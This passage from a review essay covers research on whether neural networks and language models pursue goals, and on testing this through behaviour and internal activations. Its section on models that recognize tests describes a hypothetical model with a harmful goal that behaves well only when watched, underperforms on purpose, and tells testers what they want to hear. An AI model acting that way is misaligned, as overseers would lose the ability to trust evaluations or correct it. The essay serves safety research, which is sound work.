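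Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a simple function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

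*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that a small network's steady errors may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim. It adds that a highly capable model could make very few errors and still count as incoherent if those errors were mostly variance. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Another defended the main result, arguing that a model whose mistakes vary from run to run is at least less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

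Graham and colleagues found a more basic problem with the measure. On multiple-choice questions, it comes close to this fraction:

(answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (wrong answers)

A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, because all its errors differ from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one otherwise, scores 0.125.

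This can make a model seem less coherent as it improves. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and slips twice on each of the others. It has 10 slips among 60 wrong answers, so it scores 0.17. The large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and slips once on each of five others. It has 5 slips among 15 wrong answers, so it scores 0.33, even though it slips half as often.

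Graham and colleagues reanalysed the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On these measures, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest, which undermines the claim about size. The flaw is less likely to explain the finding about long reasoning, because it raises the score when accuracy improves, and models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

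Graham and colleagues then ran their own test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 clear questions that a model was unlikely to be indifferent about, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions, no two of which a single agent could sincerely hold at once. If a share pₖ of the answers takes position k, the effective number of positions is e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. This number is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

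The 16 models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times who it was, that version described itself in five incompatible ways. Another version, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to give that answer when a user asked "Who am I?" This result fits a tendency to mention Hitler better than it fits a stable Hitler persona with Hitler's goals.

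This is a serious problem for researchers who use such models to study misaligned goals. But consistent answers don't prove that the other 16 models have goals, since a model that always declines to answer is perfectly consistent. Graham and colleagues designed their test to flag only glaring contradictions and don't claim that these models are coherent. Inconsistent results don't rule out a goal either, since a mouse on ice may want the cheese every time and still slip before reaching it.

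### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in a new situation. They assume that the agent always does what it believes will best achieve the goal, and knows exactly what its decisions lead to in the setting where an observer watches it. The observer sees its decisions and their results, but not its beliefs about how the world works.

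In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures 60% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Now suppose everyone starts taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to the level that 40% already had. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Among the 40% of patients who already had this blood pressure, treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were changed, so the data don't constrain what the AI believes about them.

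| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cure rate seen in training | 60% | 40% |
| Cure rate the AI could expect with the second drug | 40% to 100% | 20% to 80% |

The ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either treatment. If 80% of patients had naturally had this blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, the ranges would be 80% to 100% and 40% to 60%. The AI would then certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison gives the exact limit on what can be predicted under such changes. Whenever the ranges allow a decision, some set of beliefs fits all the observed behaviour and leads to that decision.

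If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer does not know how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent is secretly pursuing a substitute for the goal and the observer does not know how the two are related. If the observer knows that the substitute usually agrees with the goal, the observer can rule out some decisions, though fewer than if the agent were pursuing the goal itself.

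These theorems are a good reason to test a network in many settings, since each setting narrows the range of beliefs the network could have. An investigator can give some patients the second drug and watch what the AI does. But she can't safely create every situation that matters, such as one in which a model really could escape its developers' control.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it believes somebody is testing it. If it has a harmful goal and expects bad behaviour to lead to retraining, good behaviour serves that goal. It will then act like a harmless model in every test it recognizes, so testers can't tell from those results whether it is harmless.

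This affects every step of the procedure:

- **Prompts.** A model may follow a clearer instruction to allow a shutdown because it suspects that the testers are watching for resistance.
- **Abilities.** A model that deliberately does badly on small tasks will seem to be trying its hardest on large ones. If the tower-builder with a score of 0.75 measured badly enough to make 16.5 cm look like its limit, its score would rise to 1.
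- **Conflicts between goals.** The model can choose whatever it thinks the testers prefer, as GPT-5.5 seemed to do when a grader and users wanted different things.
- **Changed effects.** An announcement that the monitor has gone may itself look like a test.
- **Comparison with a goal-free description.** "Does what testers hope to see" may predict the results best, but it leaves open what the model will do when it thinks no one is testing it.

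Repeating a test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognize it. Suppose a model with a harmful goal has a 90% chance of recognizing each test, and misbehaves only when it doesn't. Its chance of passing 20 independent tests is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But if it behaves well whenever there is any chance that it is being tested, it will pass every test, however many are run.

Telling a model that nobody is watching is unlikely to show how it would behave unobserved. Graham and colleagues asked models whether they would quietly acquire computing power or influence, telling them in some cases that this was a safety evaluation and in others that the conversation was off the record. This was one of 20 questions they asked with different framings, and all 16 ordinary models kept to a single position on at least 17. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that didn't believe the conversation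 was off the record would also have given the same answer both times.

Better tests change the model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do with invented documents. Developers can also make tests resemble ordinary work and monitor the model after release, when a failure may do real harm. A sufficiently cautious model could still behave well throughout, and developers would then need evidence from inside the network to find its goal.

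## Testing a trained network by its internal workings

Each input to a trained network produces a set of intermediate numbers, its activations, on the way to an output. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change any of them, so they can look for a goal even in a network that behaves well in every test. They might find any of the following:

- **A marker for the target.** Certain activations are high wherever the target is, and the network heads for the place they mark.
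- **A plan.** The activations encode actions that the network has yet to take.
- **A value estimate.** Some number is higher when things are going well, like the critic's estimates in the coin agent.
- **Only local rules.** Many small rules, each with its own trigger, together lead to the target, and nothing inside stands for it.

A marker inside a network explicitly represents a goal only if the network uses it to choose actions. An investigator therefore has to show both that the marker is there and that it affects what the network does.

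### Reading activations and changing them

To find out whether a network has some piece of information, researchers train a *probe*, a small program that predicts it from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score w_k · g and picks the answer with the highest score. Here g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain the information.

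A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe detects. For example, the colour of a maze's walls may be readable from the activations without affecting where the agent goes. A large probe might also compute the answer itself, for example by finding a route from activations that record only the walls. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

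To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on its activations. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as the same maze with the cheese on the left and then on the right, and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the agent now goes left although the cheese is on the right, the copied activations helped to send it there. Interventions need controls too, because crude interference can change a network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the information being tested.

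### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the square where the agent had to choose, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

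About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in all 11 with those from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

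They then set one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place corresponding to that activation. Redirecting it was harder when the chosen place was far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

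The channels resemble Millikan's hen call because they record where the cheese is and also bring the agent to it. The study found no such marker for the corner. The agent might head there because of a general tendency to move up and to the right, without anything in the network that represents the corner as a destination.

### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike cheese, checkmate has no location that a network can mark, so a chess network's goal might show up as a plan instead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but the researchers used only the network, which suggests a move after processing the board once. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

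For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's following move should land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. In a late layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the following move with 92% accuracy. The network therefore represents a move it has not yet made and uses it to choose the present one, at least in puzzles like these.

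A later study of the same network shows that such a plan need not determine the network's final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move was the top choice at some layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves began a sequence that sacrificed material, and the network usually replaced them with quiet, safe ones.

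The network also estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, its estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. When the researchers adjusted its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective did not cause these mistakes, since it would have strongly favoured the winning moves if these positions had come up in training.

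The network does not use its estimates of later positions when it suggests a move. An investigator who found the look-ahead and the value estimate might therefore have predicted that the network would play the winning move it had found, and would have been wrong thousands of times. The full engine does use those estimates, because its search program runs the network on the later positions, and with enough search it finds the winning moves. As with Levine's thermostat, the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system.

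### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied networks that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

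Next, the researchers watched the decoded plans develop. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network seemed to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

Finally, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random weights of similar size instead.

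| Route changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan in a similar network without a probe. Certain channels, called path channels, are active on the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, while erasing 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%.

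They also compared editing these channels with editing activations using probes. When they tried to change the agent's next action by editing its own planned movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using a probe worked 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, which is why decoding information accurately from a network is a poor guide to whether the network uses it.

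The network builds its plan as follows:

1. Activations appear next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Learned local rules extend each route a few squares at a time, usually in a straight line.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes for the same box conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

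So a network can have both local rules and an explicit plan, because the rules build the plan. Knowing the rules also helped the researchers get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by strengthening the rules that extend routes.

The network prefers short routes, as expected, because it lost 0.1 points for every step during training. But the researchers found that the path channels do not encode a route's length. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses competing routes. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes thus resembles the tendency of Dennett's chess program to move its queen early.

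Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' narrow sense, meaning that it has both an internal search and an explicit objective. The evidence for a search is strong, but the case for an explicit objective is more debatable. Some channels mark the targets, and activation spreading back from them partly serves as a value estimate, but it doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network seems to explicitly represent the goal of getting boxes to targets, but only implicitly represent the goal of doing so quickly.

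### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest.

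Mirroring or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This may not rule out a habit such as the maze agent's tendency to head for the top right. If the original grids already had goals on every side, a bias towards one side would have helped about as often as it hurt, and the averages might not have revealed it.

The researchers then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. In this setting, 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

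Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it explained how keys work and told the model that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door, even when there was no door. Removing those instructions would show whether the attraction to keys came from training.

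The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid and its planned moves, before and after it reasoned in writing about its next step.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |
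| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |

The map decoded from the model placed the goal and the agent less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. A linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for a more flexible probe, so the model does not store the map in a simple form. During reasoning, the model seems to replace some of its information about the map and the longer plan with information about the next move. Random guessing would get five moves right only about once in a thousand tries, but that rate is easy to beat because many routes repeat the same move.

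A decoded map might help to show whether a model's mistakes come from a bad map or a weak goal. Everitt and colleagues made this distinction by measuring abilities separately. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a faulty map. However, the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes more moves count as optimal.

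None of this shows that the model uses the map the probes found. The researchers made pairs of grids that called for different moves and patched activations from one into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer always changed it, but doing this at the part of the text that describes the grid is close to showing the model the other grid. The information may be spread over many layers, or the model may choose its moves by some other means. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success when they copied a code-writing model's encoding of its next sub-task.

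### What capable agents must contain

Some theorems imply that sufficiently capable agents must have a model of their surroundings, however they were trained. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent always does nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its surroundings, and is told what each change is, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof covers almost all tasks in which the agent's decision affects its payoff but not its surroundings.

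Suppose, for example, that a player bets on whether a light will be on. Left alone, the light is on 20% of the time. An experimenter announces that she will switch it on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The light will then be on with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), which is one half when q is 0.375. A player who always makes the better bet will change from "off" to "on" at that point, and an observer who sees the value of q at which the bet changes can calculate the 20%. Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind reveal the whole causal structure that matters to the agent's goal.

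Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that follow instructions over many steps. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability, and a robot must press it ten times. The robot succeeds if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than k times. If the probability is 0.7, the right arm is the better choice when k is 6 (a 65% chance of success) and the left arm is better when k is 7 (62%). An observer who sees the robot switch arms between these values can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten.

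In general, an observer can estimate the probability P of any such event with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes need not contain such a model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to surroundings they can only partly observe.

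The theorems show that the agent "contains" a world model only in the weak sense that somebody could calculate one from its policy. They do not show that the agent has internal states that stand for parts of the world. A version of Block's machine with a long enough list of correct actions would also contain a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for many different things, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

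These theorems do not establish anything similar for goals, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal, whereas planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. A player who wanted to lose her bets would change from "on" to "off" at the same value of q, so two agents can have the same world model and opposite goals.

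A weaker conclusion does follow for goals that an agent receives as instructions. If two instructions call for different actions in the same situation, something inside the agent must differ between the two cases. But if training gives an agent one permanent goal, nothing inside it needs to vary with the goal, which may be implicit in the parameters as a whole. Marking an outcome internally, as the Sokoban network marks its targets, might well be efficient for an agent that reaches that outcome by many different routes, but this has not been proved.

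### Whether there is a goal to find

Goal realists expect a system that pursues a goal to have a distinct internal state or mechanism responsible for it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes this view and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. Goal reductionists, such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), hold that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behaviour. On their view, a full explanation of a network's behaviour leaves no further fact about its goal to discover.

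Rajcic and Søgaard give three reasons to doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. One is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by very different means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, but this shows only that they couldn't find a code common to separately trained networks. The maze and Sokoban studies looked for activations inside a single network and then checked their effects, which doesn't require other networks to work the same way.

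Another reason is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. The frog example raises the same problem. As with the kimu, the best way to predict what the mouse will do next is to look at what its internal state responds to.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research suggesting that mouse brains encode how far the animal has progressed through a task, so mice may not need to represent the goal itself. Something similar could be true of GPT-OSS-20B, since probes could estimate its distance from the goal square. This would be evidence against a realist view that requires a marker for the target, but not against one that accepts any internal state that guides the system towards it.

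On the realist view, one state is responsible for a goal, so changing that state should redirect behaviour in many situations at once, and the system should use its existing skills to reach the new target. On the reductionist view, the goal only summarizes many separate habits, so changing one habit should leave the others unchanged. The Sokoban network fits the realist view when it moves boxes to targets and the reductionist view when it favours short routes. The maze network is in between, because editing one activation often redirected it, but not always.

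Finding a goal inside a network is harder when nobody knows which goal to look for. Mini and colleagues knew to look for a representation of the cheese, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes on moves that the agent went on to make. If a language model has a harmful goal but never acts on it during testing, its behaviour provides no examples for training a probe. Developers would have to guess the goal from the model's training history, create examples of it some other way, and then check whether changing the internal states they found changed what the model did.
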